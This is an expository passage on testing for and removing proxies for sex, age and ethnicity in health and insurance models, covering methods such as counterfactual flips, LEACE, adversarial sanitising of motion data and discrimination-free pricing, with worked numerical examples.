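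The results from the three versions of the lung data are what we would expect if the method works. The correlation is strong where the researchers had created a shortcut and not statistically significant where they had removed one.

The skin model encoded age strongly, acne patients were far younger than other patients, and the model missed more acne in older people. Yet the correlation was not significant, and Brown and colleagues conclude that the unfairness probably has another main cause, such as acne looking different in older skin. I would not rely heavily on this example, because the correlation of 0.18 is hardly different from the 0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original lung data. With around 100 models, each figure is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

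A model that guesses at random has the same error rates at every age, so damaging a model can make it look fairer. Brown and colleagues therefore excluded models with an AUROC below 0.8, but in the original lung data the fairer models were still somewhat less accurate. The result for race is more convincing because some of the models that encoded race less were fairer and just as accurate.

The test can also fail if the scaling barely changes how much the embedding reveals, or if some groups are too small for a stable measure of fairness. It tests a training method, so it can't be run on a finished model alone. For a small model trained on a table of daily averages, 125 training runs take little computing time. Apple's behavioural model took 16 hours to train on eight specialised processors, so 125 runs on the same hardware would take about 12 weeks.

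### Changing the inputs until the decision flips

Some tests require only that the tester can submit altered records to the model. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) describes one that starts with people a model has rejected. For each person, the researchers generate 100 altered profiles that the model would accept, changing the original as little as possible. A separate classifier, trained to predict sex from the same features, then labels each profile. If women's profiles often have to look male before the model accepts them, but men's rarely have to look female, the researchers take this as a warning of bias.

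The researchers tried this on the Adult census data, with models that predict high income without being given sex or marital status. For seven ordinary models, the classifier labelled 77% to 81% of the women's altered profiles as male, and only 7% to 10% of the men's as female. The difference remained large for most models when they kept only six features with weak correlations to the protected attributes.

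Counting flips can make a weak proxy look much stronger than it is. Suppose the insurer gives a discount to anyone who averages at least 8,000 steps a day. As in the earlier example, men average 8,000 steps and women 7,000, with a standard deviation of 3,000, so a classifier that sees only steps will guess "man" above 7,500. Among refused customers whose sex it guesses correctly, raising steps to 8,000 changes the classifier's guess for every woman and for none of the men. The flip rates are 100% and 0%, the widest possible gap, although steps predict sex with an AUROC of only 0.59.

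Comparing probabilities is more informative. In this example, a customer with 6,000 steps has a 54% chance of being a woman, and one with 8,000 steps has a 49% chance. Cornacchia and colleagues look for proxies by checking which altered features go with the largest changes in probability. In the reduced census data, these features included working hours, education and clerical jobs.

The result also depends on the classifier and the sample. In a German credit dataset, the classifier predicted sex with an AUROC of only 0.71, and the test set had 100 people. The flip rate for women ranged from 0% to 71% across the ordinary models.

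A model with a small difference in flips can still be unfair. One census model, trained with a method meant to reduce bias, had a difference of 8 points, compared with 67 for logistic regression. But the share of high earners it recognised differed by 14 points between men and women, compared with 5 points for logistic regression.

The search may also produce impossible profiles. If it raises a woman's resting calories by 166 kcal without changing her weight, height or age, her profile is by definition a man's under the Mifflin–St Jeor equation.

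For a cleaner test, the insurer can recalculate each customer's calorie columns as if the watch profile listed the other sex, leave everything else unchanged and see how the score changes. The watch would have produced this recalculated record if the same customer, behaving the same way, had entered the other sex, so any change in the score comes from that entry. If the manufacturer keeps its equation secret, the insurer can estimate the effect by switching the profile on a test watch. The test covers only calculated columns, so it misses differences in how men and women walk or sleep.

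### Looking for the group in feature contributions

An analyst who can run a model repeatedly can also estimate how much each feature contributes to each score. Shapley values, from game theory, assign each feature a share of the difference between a person's score and the average score. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value. If every extra 1,000 steps lowers the risk score by 2 points, steps contribute −4 points to the score of a customer who walks 2,000 steps more than average.

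Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), proposes training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from these contributions. A feature that the model ignores contributes zero to everyone's score, so it can't help the classifier, however much it reveals about sex. Mougan Navarro calls it equal treatment when the contributions have the same distribution in both groups. In that case, no classifier can do better than an AUROC of 0.5.

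Because the contributions add up to the score, a model that meets this standard also gives both groups the same distribution of scores. The reverse is not true. Suppose women's lower step counts raise their scores, and their longer sleep lowers them by the same amount. The two groups could have the same distribution of scores, but the contributions would still reveal who is a woman.

In the thesis's tests, contributions distinguished White from Black people with an AUROC of 0.62, and Asian people from those in an "other" category with one of 0.80. When Mougan Navarro assigned people to groups at random, the AUROC was 0.50.

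The AUROC here can be high even if the attribute has little effect on scores. In a linear model, each contribution is a rescaled feature, and most classifiers can predict the attribute equally well after rescaling. Their AUROC would be the same whether 1,000 steps changed the score by 2 points or by 0.002. The test therefore works much like a probe limited to the features that the model uses. A model also fails the test if it uses any feature whose distribution differs between groups, even if that feature is a sound measure of health.

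The version of Shapley values that changes one feature while leaving the others alone is better for testing whether a model uses an attribute. Another version takes correlations between features into account, so it can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses.

### Finding proxies inside the model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) looks for proxies in a model's intermediate steps. It defines a model as having proxy use if one of these steps is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. The same researchers had earlier applied this definition to privacy in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017).

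If *X* is the result of the step and *Z* is the protected attribute, their measure of association is:

Association = 1 − [*H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains about *X* once *Z* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 0 if *X* and *Z* are independent and 1 if each completely determines the other.

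Influence is the chance that a person's outcome changes when the result of that step is replaced with the result for another, randomly chosen person. Datta and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of the two figures, and a step counts as proxy use only if it exceeds both.

The association runs in both directions because almost any table with enough columns predicts sex. A measure based only on how well *X* predicts *Z* would therefore flag nearly every model. Sex does not predict the whole table, so the association stays low unless a step in the model isolates the information about sex.

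This approach can find proxies that a comparison of outcomes would miss. In one of the paper's examples, a bank uses zip codes to favour White applicants, but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. An insurer could similarly infer sex perfectly from calories, then give a discount to men who opened its email and women who did not. If half of each sex opened the email, men and women would get the discount equally often, but the women who got it would be those least likely to claim it. The step that infers sex has an association of 1 with sex. Its influence is 0.5, because a randomly chosen replacement has the other sex half the time, which always changes the outcome.

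As with mutual information, a small association can still matter. A step that correctly identifies the sex of 70% of men and 70% of women has an association of only 0.06.

Datta and colleagues tested the method on a decision tree trained on the Adult data without sex. The tree's first split used the column that includes "husband" and "wife", and this split was strongly associated with sex and influential. They also examined the rule for promoting firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US discrimination case. The parts for lieutenants and captains had associations with race of 0.051 and 0.060, compared with 0.044 for the whole rule. With only 118 firefighters, such small differences could be due to chance.

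Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether the proxy use a test finds is acceptable. A credit model in their paper, for example, used unemployment, which was weakly associated with sex but may be a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

The method requires the model's full rules because, as the paper proves, no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. A model might add 5 points for customers it infers are women and then subtract those points, which gives the same scores as a model that never infers sex. The test's result therefore depends on how the model is written, and a dishonest builder could rewrite it to hide a proxy. The published software handles linear models, decision trees, random forests and rule lists. It can miss a proxy made up of many weak steps, which is probably how a large neural network would encode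 sex.

### Which test a team can run

The choice of test depends mainly on how much access a team has to the model. Every test in the table also requires the protected attribute, or a good estimate of it, for at least a sample of people.

| What the team has | Test it can run |
|---|---|
| Scores and true outcomes | Accuracy within groups |
| The ability to submit altered records | Decision flips, switched watch profiles, feature contributions |
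| Embeddings and the layer that turns them into scores | Erasure |
| Training data and code | Shortcut testing |
| The model's full rules | Proxy use |

An insurer that buys finished scores can only compare results within groups, which may reveal a problem but not its cause. It should therefore ask the vendor to let it submit altered records. Switching the sex in the watch profile is a good first test, because it needs no sex classifier and shows how many points the score changes.

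Teams that have only embeddings can use toolkits such as *ShortKit-ML*, which Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) built for medical images. It includes 20 methods for detecting shortcuts, and the researchers tested the 13 that work on embeddings without access to the model's internals. Three of the 13 raised a false alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms.

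Even then, agreement between the methods is mainly evidence of leakage. Cajas and colleagues define a shortcut as information about the attribute that remains in the embedding once the true outcome is known, and a model may ignore that information. To show that the model uses it, the team would still need the layer that turns the embedding into a score.

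## Removing the information from data and embeddings

Erasure is a transformation of features or embeddings meant to remove information about a protected attribute. If a probe can predict sex from an insurer's table, the insurer can apply erasure before training a health model or passing embeddings to another company. The methods range from dropping a column to training a neural network that rewrites the data. A new probe can often still recover some information about the attribute afterwards, and the more thorough methods can also remove information about health.

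### Dropping suspect features

The simplest procedure is to remove the column most strongly correlated with sex, retrain the probe on the rest, and repeat until its AUROC is close to 0.5. Ceccon and colleagues tested only the first step on two of their datasets, without adding any label bias. In the income data, which has strong proxies for marital status, removing the strongest one sharply reduced both the selection-rate gap and the gap in how many high earners the model recognised. In the employment data, where the proxies for ethnicity are weak, it made almost no difference.

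Dropping columns works well when a few of them carry most of the information about sex, age or ethnicity and add little else. For example, if the table already contains weight and height, a calculated figure for resting calories adds only the sex and age in the user's profile.

Dropping columns works badly when the information is spread over many of them. The formula in "How calorie, step and sleep figures come to carry sex, age and ethnicity" gives an AUROC of 0.86 for 27 independent features that each differ by 0.3 standard deviations between groups. Dropping 14 of them lowers the AUROC only to 0.78. To get below 0.6, the insurer would have to drop all but one.

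### Subtracting group means

The insurer can instead keep a column and shift its values until men and women have the same average. In the steps example, men average 8,000 steps a day and women 7,000, so the insurer would subtract 500 from each man's count and add 500 to each woman's. A more general version, which He et al. call post-hoc orthogonalization, regresses every feature on the protected attributes and removes the part they predict. It can handle age, and it can handle several attributes at once.

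In a linear model, shifting the columns removes all of the 10-point penalty from label bias, because no weighted sum of the shifted columns can differ between men and women on average. Deleting the sex column left part of the penalty in place. Shifting also returns the weight on steps to its true value of 2 points per 1,000 steps.

But the shift also hides any real difference in risk that comes from walking less. If the watch missed some of the women's steps, the shift corrects the error. As with deletion, only outside evidence can show which case applies.

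Subtracting each sex's mean also requires knowing the sex of every customer the model scores, not just those in the training data. It equalises only the averages, so men and women may still differ in how much their steps vary.

### Aligning distributions

Feldman and colleagues, whose test for the 80% rule appears in "Testing whether data or embeddings contain the attribute", altered their datasets by aligning the groups' whole distributions. They found each person's percentile within their own group, then replaced the person's value with the one at the same percentile of a distribution midway between those of the groups.

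Suppose men's steps average 8,000 with a standard deviation of 3,000, and women's average 7,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500. If both follow normal curves, the midway distribution has an average of 7,500 and a standard deviation of 2,250. A man with 11,000 steps and a woman with 8,500 are both at the 84th percentile of their group, so both values become 9,750. The order of people within each group stays the same. An insurer that wants to keep more of the original information can move each value only part of the way toward the midway distribution.

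After full alignment, steps alone reveal nothing about sex, but steps combined with other columns still might. In the earlier example, evening activity and weekend activity each already have the same distribution in men and women, so alignment changes neither column, and the two together still identify everyone's sex.

The method also needs enough people in each group to estimate percentiles. Two sexes, six age bands and four ethnic groups make 48 combinations, so an insurer with data on 1,000 customers would have about 21 people in each on average. Newer methods cited by He and colleagues seek independence between the attribute and all the features jointly. This would deal with combinations of columns, but it is a much harder estimation problem.

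### Linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023), whose name is short for "least-squares concept erasure", introduced a method that acts on all columns together and comes with a proof. The paper shows that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average on every feature. The result holds for any convex measure of error, which includes the ones that common classifiers minimise. LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps:

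1. Rescale and rotate the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance.
2. Find the directions in which the features are correlated with the attribute, and remove each person's deviation from the average in those directions.
3. Undo the rescaling and rotation.

The full formula is:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is a person's features, *μ* is their average over everyone, *W* does the rescaling, *W*⁺ undoes it, and *P* picks out the directions correlated with the attribute. For an attribute with two values, such as sex, this simplifies to:

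*r*(*x*) = *x* − *δ*(*Â* − *p*) / *R*²

*δ* is the gap between women's and men's averages on each feature, and *p* is the share of women. *Â* is the best linear guess of a person's sex from their features, and *R*² measures how good that guess is, as in "How much bias survives when the attribute is deleted". The average of *Â* differs between the sexes by exactly *R*², so dividing by *R*² makes the correction remove the whole gap *δ*. Subtracting group means uses almost the same expression, *x* − *δ*(*A* − *p*), with the recorded sex *A* in place of the guess. Because LEACE uses the guess, it needs people's sex only for the data on which the insurer fits it.

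Many transformations make the averages equal. Among those that only multiply the features by fixed weights and add constants, LEACE changes the data least, measured by average squared distance.

If half the customers in a table of weight, height, age and resting calories are women, and the sexes have the same average weight, height and age, LEACE changes only the calorie column. The Mifflin–St Jeor equation adds 5 kcal for men and subtracts 161 for women, and LEACE replaces both numbers with their average, −78. The 40-year-old man and woman from the earlier example would then both get 1,484.5 kcal, and no probe of any kind could tell them apart.

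At the other extreme, if steps are the only column, LEACE has no other data from which to predict sex. It can then equalise the averages only by giving everyone the same count, 7,500, which makes the column useless.

### What the linear guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the data on which the insurer fits LEACE. With many columns and few people, a linear guess can match everyone's recorded sex by chance. If the same weights separate new men and women only half as well, LEACE removes only half the gap in their averages. Fitting LEACE on single records and then using averages of them may cause similar trouble. In the chest X-ray experiment described in "Testing whether a model uses the attribute", a linear probe still recovered sex from one model's embeddings after LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.683, possibly because *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* fitted LEACE on single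 X-rays but probed each patient's average. An insurer that fits LEACE on daily records and then trains on weekly averages could have the same problem.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only averages. Suppose that after erasure, men's and women's step counts are both normally distributed with an average of 7,500, but the standard deviation is 3,000 for men and 1,500 for women. A linear probe finds no difference between the sexes because the averages are equal. A nonlinear probe can guess "woman" for anyone within about 2,040 steps of 7,500 and "man" for everyone else, which would correctly classify about 83% of women and 50% of men.

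A neural network that predicts disease can learn the same pattern, so its scores can still depend on sex. Decisions based on a linear score can also differ between groups, because LEACE makes average scores equal but does not guarantee equal selection rates. If the insurer gives a discount to everyone above 10,000 steps, 20% of these men qualify but only 5% of the women.

For deep networks, *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies the method to every layer in turn. This removes linear information at each layer, but a nonlinear layer can still use any remaining differences between groups beyond their averages.

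### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to hide an attribute from nonlinear models as well. It trains two neural networks with opposing goals. An encoder turns a person's data into an embedding, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute from that embedding. The objective has two parts:

Encoder: minimise *L*(task) − *λ* × *L*(attribute)

Adversary: minimise *L*(attribute)

*L*(task) is the error in predicting something useful, such as heart disease, and *L*(attribute) is the adversary's error in predicting sex. A larger *λ* gives more weight to hiding sex and less to predicting disease. Training updates the encoder while the adversary stays fixed, then updates the adversary to adapt to the changed encoder, and repeats.

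When training ends, the adversary may do no better than guessing, yet a new probe trained on the finished embeddings often does much better. One cause is that the encoder is trained only against the current adversary at each step. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the adversary has learned this code. The encoder can swap the two values. The adversary is then wrong about everyone, which is the best possible result for the encoder's objective, but the number still reveals sex perfectly. A new probe can learn the swapped code from just a few labelled examples.

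Real encoders change more gradually, and the adversary gets repeated chances to adapt. But it usually has only a limited number of updates before the encoder changes again, whereas a new probe can train for as long as it needs on fixed embeddings. The new probe can also be a larger network, or a different type of model that detects patterns the adversary could not. An insurer should therefore report the scores of several new probes rather than the adversary's final score.

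### Hiding sex in motion recordings

Researchers have applied adversarial training to the raw motion recordings that phones and watches turn into step counts. They aim to alter the recording on the device so that an app can still recognise walking or jogging and count steps, but cannot infer the user's sex.

A well-known early attempt comes from Boutet, Frindel and colleagues (2020), in *DYSAN*. Their sanitiser, a network that rewrites each 2.5-second window of motion, minimises a weighted combination of three terms:

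*α* × (½ − balanced error rate for gender) + *λ* × (error for activity) + *β* × (distortion of the signal)

The weights add up to 1. Boutet and colleagues trained 36 versions with different weights, and the phone regularly switches to whichever currently gives its user the best compromise. The first term has the weakness described above, because it keeps falling when the adversary, which they call the discriminator, is wrong more than half the time. They reduce this problem by retraining the discriminator between rounds.

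The sanitiser was trained on MotionSense, a dataset collected from 24 people carrying a phone in their front pocket. On raw data, classifiers identified gender with 98.5% accuracy. After sanitising, the best of several classifiers reached 61% on MotionSense and 57% on MobiAct, a second dataset whose 58 participants were not in the sanitiser's training data. Accuracy in recognising activities fell from an average of 97% to between 78% and 92%, depending on the classifier.

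The number of steps detected in the MotionSense recordings rose by 6.5%, from 14,387 to 15,321. Three earlier sanitisers, which Boutet and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, changed the count by −12%, +29% and +64%. These are totals, so errors for individual people may be larger and partly cancel out.

Such figures can also change a lot when a sanitiser is rebuilt. The original paper on one of the rebuilt sanitisers reported a gender-inference accuracy of 64% on MotionSense, but the rebuilt version gave 96%. Boutet and colleagues attribute this to differences in the network. Averages can mislead as well. When the researchers used one fixed version of DySan for everyone, gender could be inferred with 80% confidence for 60% of MobiAct users.

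*Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge* (2020) tested an attacker who trains a new classifier on the altered recordings. The attacker recovered gender less successfully when the alterations included randomness than when they were deterministic. This fits the example of the swapped code, since a new classifier can learn to reverse a fixed change.

Newer sanitisers resist attackers better. *CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025) used a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise, to create a new motion recording that keeps the user's activity and steers away from their actual gender. The table compares methods on MotionSense, using attackers trained on raw data. The last column shows how far the attackers' accuracy in predicting gender was from 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

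| Method | Accuracy for activity | Gender accuracy, points from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw data) | 97.5% | 43.5 |
| MaSS | 79.9% | 6.9 |
| ObscureNet | 95.0% | 3.5 |
| PrivDiffuser | 96.3% | 0.04 |
| CLOAK | 97.2% | 0.02 |

Yang and Ardakanian then trained new attackers on CLOAK's output. One type of network reached 54% and another 57%, so the tests with old attackers had slightly overstated the protection. *SoK* (2026), a review of motion privacy in virtual and augmented reality, warns that results can differ substantially between attackers that adapt to a defence and those that do not, which makes studies hard to compare. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tries to hide people's identity in recordings of body movement, tests against both kinds.

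An accuracy of 57% is low for a single window, but a phone records thousands a day. If errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 windows, or about four minutes of movement, would be right about 92% of the time. Errors for the same person tend to repeat, so the true figure would be lower, but measuring how much lower would require a test that combines each person's windows. The same 24 people appear in both CLOAK's training and test data, so the result may not hold for new users.

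A more basic problem for the insurer is that a sanitiser that preserves step counts also preserves the information in them. Surma and colleagues predicted sex from a week of step counts, and a model could still do so after perfect sanitising of the underlying motion if the counts stayed the same. Boutet and colleagues acknowledge that the list of recognised activities would similarly reveal gender if men and women did different activities. This does not happen in their datasets because everyone followed the same routine.

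### An audit of four erasure methods

The broadest recent comparison is the August 2026 audit by Khan and colleagues, who tested 11 models that recognise people by gaze, voice, typing or gait, on nine datasets. They applied four erasure methods to the finished embeddings, then trained new probes to predict gender and measured how well the embeddings could still be used to recognise people. They tested some models with several datasets or sets of inputs, so there are 26 comparisons for each method.

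| Method | How it works | Largest fall in gender accuracy (points) | Largest rise (points) | Comparisons where accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVE | Removes directions associated with gender | 19 | 7 | 6 of 26 |
| HSIC | Reduces a measure of statistical dependence on gender | 32 | 4 | 7 of 26 |
| AED | Adversarial training of an encoder and decoder | 38 | 19 | 6 of 26 |
| PASS | Suppresses gender while preserving the embedding's geometry | 15 | 22 | 10 of 26 |

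No method worked in every case. Voice embeddings initially revealed the most about gender, but it was also easiest to remove from them. AED lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 86.1% to 52.1% for one voice model and from 94.8% to 57.0% for the other, with almost no loss in recognising speakers. Typing embeddings predicted gender with only 61% to 69% accuracy before removal, but erasing it often made typists much harder to recognise.

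The most extreme case was a model that combines touchscreen typing with motion data. Its equal error rate, the error rate when it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often, was 12.2%. IVE raised this to 44.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 63.5% to 55.4%. PASS lowered that accuracy almost as much, to 56.9%, but left the equal error rate nearly unchanged at 12.3%.

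Gait is the closest of the four to smartwatch data. Across the ten gait comparisons, probes identified gender with 50% to 70% accuracy before erasure. The table shows the results for the larger gait dataset, which covers 640 people.

| Gait model | Before | IVE | HSIC | AED | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whuGAIT | 61.9% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 61.6% | 62.8% |
| FG-FCN | 70.4% | 66.9% | 53.5% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
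| FG-RN | 69.5% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 55.8% | 69.2% |
| ST | 63.7% | 61.5% | 62.1% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| ACT | 67.3% | 68.6% | 64.5% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

HSIC nearly hid gender in one model and AED nearly hid it in another, but no method brought gender leakage in the last model below 64.5%. An insurer could not have chosen the right method from the initial leakage, because FG-FCN and FG-RN started within a percentage point of each other but responded to different methods.

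Khan and colleagues think the arrangement of information within an embedding matters more than the amount. A method can remove gender and leave identity intact if gender occupies its own directions, but if the same directions carry both, removing one damages the other. This explanation fits the voice and typing results, but they infer it from how well erasure worked, so it still needs a test that measures the arrangement first and then predicts how well erasure will work.

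Where accuracy rose, either the transformation made existing information about gender easier for a probe to read, or the rise was due to chance. The transformation receives only the embedding, so it cannot add any such information. The largest rise, from 56.9% to 79.2% with PASS, came from a gaze dataset of 96 people. If a third of them were in the test set, the 95% interval for the starting figure alone would be about 17 points either way. Khan and colleagues publish no intervals. They also conclude that every model leaks gender, although two gait models on the smaller dataset scored 50.2% and 50.6%, no better than guessing.

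### When sex or age is medically relevant

The main argument against erasure in medicine is that sex and age help to interpret other measurements and are also risk factors for many diseases. For example, under the heart-rate formula in "Bias measured in health models and trackers", 110 beats a minute is moderate exercise for a 75-year-old but not for a 25-year-old. A model with no information about age must treat a heart rate of 110 the same way for both.

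Supporters of erasure can point to cases where a model uses age or sex as a shortcut. In the chest X-ray experiment, erasing demographic information narrowed the gap in missed disease between younger and older adults. Erasure also limits what other people can do with shared data. In an example from He and colleagues, a hospital shares X-ray embeddings so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The recipients don't need to know which patients had a chest tube, beyond what the diagnosis implies, so the hospital has good reason to remove that information.

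Critics reply that hiding an attribute does not make a model fair. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* cites earlier work by Petersen and colleagues for this point. In its own results, for example, erasure reversed the gap for patients over 80 with one of the models instead of closing it.

He and colleagues prove that part of this conflict is unavoidable. Return to the wellness app, where 20% of men and 10% of women develop heart disease. Suppose a linear score averages 60 among people who will develop it and 20 among people who won't, whatever their sex. Men then average 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28, and women 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24. In general:

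Gap in average scores = difference in disease rates × (average score of sick people − average score of healthy people)

Here the gap between men's and women's average scores is 0.1 × 40 = 4 points, and LEACE requires it to be zero. If disease rates differ, the insurer must either accept a score that no longer separates sick from healthy people on average, or give different average scores to equally healthy men and women. For example, moving both averages to 26 gives sick women 62 and sick men 58. The effect can be larger with age. If 2% of 30-year-olds and 20% of 70-year-olds develop the disease, equalising the averages moves the two groups 7.2 points relative to each other.

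He and colleagues therefore propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises averages separately for people with and without the disease. Men and women can then have different average scores, but only because their disease rates differ. Fitting it requires each person's diagnosis and attribute, but applying it to new customers requires neither. In the chest X-ray test, TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear models had lost with LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, probes could still detect chest tubes, but not much better than after LEACE. On celebrity photographs, the improvement was mostly for pairs of attributes that were strongly associated with each other.

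The choice between LEACE and TC-LEACE depends on whether the recorded diagnoses are right. Suppose that 20% of both men and women develop heart disease, and doctors miss half of the women's cases. The records again show 20% for men and 10% for women, but now the 4-point gap is an error. TC-LEACE would preserve it, because it treats the recorded rates as true, while LEACE would remove it. If the recorded rates are correct, LEACE creates an error that TC-LEACE avoids. An insurer that trusts its diagnoses may not need erasure, since it can instead keep the attribute and use it to correct the model's predictions, as described in "Using the attribute in training to correct predictions".

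## Using the attribute in training to correct predictions

A model trained without sex may use other columns as proxies for it. Including sex in training can prevent this, because the model then has a better source for the same information. The insurer can remove the influence of sex afterwards by averaging the model's predictions for each person with sex set to male and to female.

### Averaging over the attribute

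In the steps example from "How much bias survives when the attribute is deleted", label bias makes every woman's recorded risk 10 points too low. A regression without sex attributes part of this error to steps, so it subtracts 1.73 points for every 1,000 steps instead of the true 2. When sex is included, the sex term accounts for the whole error. The regression then estimates the effect of steps by comparing women with women and men with men, and subtracts the correct 2 points.

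The insurer can't use that regression as it stands, because it takes 10 points off every woman's score. It needs a second step:

1. Fit a model *f*(*x*, *a*) that predicts the outcome from the features *x* and the attribute *a*.
2. Score every customer with the average of *f* over a fixed mix of *a*, ignoring the customer's own sex.

*h*(*x*) = Σ *p*\*(*a*) *f*(*x*, *a*)

Here *p*\*(*a*) is the weight on each value of the attribute, such as one half for men and one half for women. With those weights, everyone in the steps example loses 5 points. Women now score 2 points higher than men on average, which is the true effect of walking 1,000 fewer steps.

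An ideal attribute-blind model computes a similar average, but with different weights:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *x*) *f*(*x*, *a*)

The weight *p*(*a* | *x*) is the chance that someone with features *x* belongs to group *a*. A customer who walks 3,000 steps has a 62% chance of being a woman, so she or he receives 62% of the women's penalty. If everyone is given the same weights, a customer's share of the penalty no longer depends on their step count.

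The 5 points that everyone loses are still an error. If the insurer knows that men's records are right, it can remove the error by putting all the weight on "man", which means scoring every customer as if they were a man. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* proposes two corrections for race in predictions about defendants awaiting trial in New York. One of them similarly treats minority defendants as if they were White.

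### Discrimination-free insurance prices

The averaging procedure goes back at least to Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. They wanted to keep contentious predictors, such as zip codes and credit scores, without letting them act as proxies. They tested the method on data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers, and reported that it predicted better than a model without those predictors.

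Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, gave essentially the same procedure a basis in probability theory. They illustrate it with invented health-insurance data in which 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers are women. The table shows claim rates, and its last two columns show what each pricing method would predict.

| | Women | Men | Attribute-blind | Averaged |
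|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

The extra charge for smoking is more than three times as large under the attribute-blind prices (0.053) as under the averaged prices (0.016). Most of the 0.053 is a charge for being a woman. If women had smoked less than men, the blind prices would have understated the cost of smoking instead.

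Averaged prices may not cover the insurer's costs. In this example, they add up to 110.77 predicted claims, but there were 112. Lindholm and colleagues suggest adding the same amount to every price, scaling all prices up, or changing the weights used in the average. Raising the weight on women from 44.8%, their share of customers, to 48.3% makes the predicted total match the actual one.

Men also pay for some of women's claims. Women account for 53.6% of claims but pay 47.8% of premiums under blind prices and 45.7% under averaged prices. If men can buy cheaper cover from a competitor that charges by sex, some may leave.

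Averaging also doesn't guarantee equal results for groups. The same researchers give an example in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) where the attribute adds no predictive information beyond the other features. The blind price then equals the averaged price, which they consider free of discrimination, yet it fails all three of the most popular tests of group fairness.

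Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, propose a newer method that adjusts the probabilities behind a price until small changes in the attribute no longer affect the price. To avoid cross-subsidies, they also require expected losses to stay at their original level. If a price is just the expected loss of people with the same permitted features, this requirement seems to leave the attribute-blind price unchanged. The method would then matter mainly for prices that include a margin for risk. When there are several attributes, the method finds an adjustment for each and combines them into a compromise.

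### Where averaging fails

The procedure needs predictions for combinations that may never occur. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. No man has one, so the data can't show what a man with that degree would cost.

Calorie data creates the same problem. If the insurer's table contains weight, height, age and resting calories, a man and a woman can't have the same values in all four columns, because the Mifflin–St Jeor equation gives them different calories at the same weight, height and age. A linear regression therefore can't separate the effect of sex on outcomes from the effect of calories. A neural network would return a prediction for a man with a woman's calorie figure, but the insurer would have no customer data to check it against. The simplest solution is to drop the calorie column before training.

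Apple's behavioural embedding has a milder version of this problem across all its features. Its AUROC for sex is 0.999, so very few women have data like a typical man's. Averaging therefore works best with moderate proxies, such as steps, and is unreliable with very strong ones.

Averaging also removes necessary corrections. In the earlier example, where the watch misses some of women's steps because more women push prams, averaging makes women's scores 2 points too high relative to men's, compared with 1.95 points after deletion.

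In the bowel cancer study, family history was a much stronger predictor for White participants than for Black participants. An averaged model would give it an intermediate weight for everyone, much as the race-blind model did. An insurer facing such a difference should use *f*(*x*, *a*) directly, which requires knowing each customer's ethnicity when it calculates the score.

### Train then mask

In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019) adapted the idea to yes-or-no decisions. They trained a classifier on every feature, including the attribute, then set the attribute to the same value for everyone. Finally, they added a constant to all scores, chosen to give the highest accuracy on separate data.

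The table shows their results for linear classifiers. The attributes are sex for income, age for credit and race for reoffending. Gaps in selection rates are in percentage points. The last row shows an older method that changes some training labels to make the groups' success rates more equal.

| Method | Income: accuracy | Gap | Credit: accuracy | Gap | Reoffending: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
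| Attribute included | 82.5% | 17.0 | 75% | 26 | 76.8% | 35 |
| Attribute deleted | 82.4% | 16.3 | 73% | 23 | 76.5% | 22 |
| Train then mask | 82.3% | 9.2 | 74% | 19 | 76.6% | 20 |
| Labels changed | 80.7% | 5.3 | 73% | 20 | 74.7% | 23 |

Masking helped most in the income data, where it cut the gap by almost half with nearly no loss of accuracy. In the reoffending data, it helped little more than deletion did. The credit dataset has only 1,000 people, so differences of a point or two there could be due to chance.

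The method's guarantee holds only if the model ranks people within a group the same way in every group. A linear model without interactions always meets this condition. The phone data in "Bias measured in health models and trackers" would violate it, because morning phone use was associated with less depression in young adults and more in older ones. Masking everyone as "young" would apply the pattern found in young adults to a 70-year-old.

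Ghili and colleagues choose the constant that gives the most accurate predictions, but if the labels are biased, this will be the constant that best reproduces those biased labels.

### Reweighting the training data

Averaging and masking stop features from acting as proxies, but they do not correct any gap that remains between groups. Other methods aim to reduce that gap directly.

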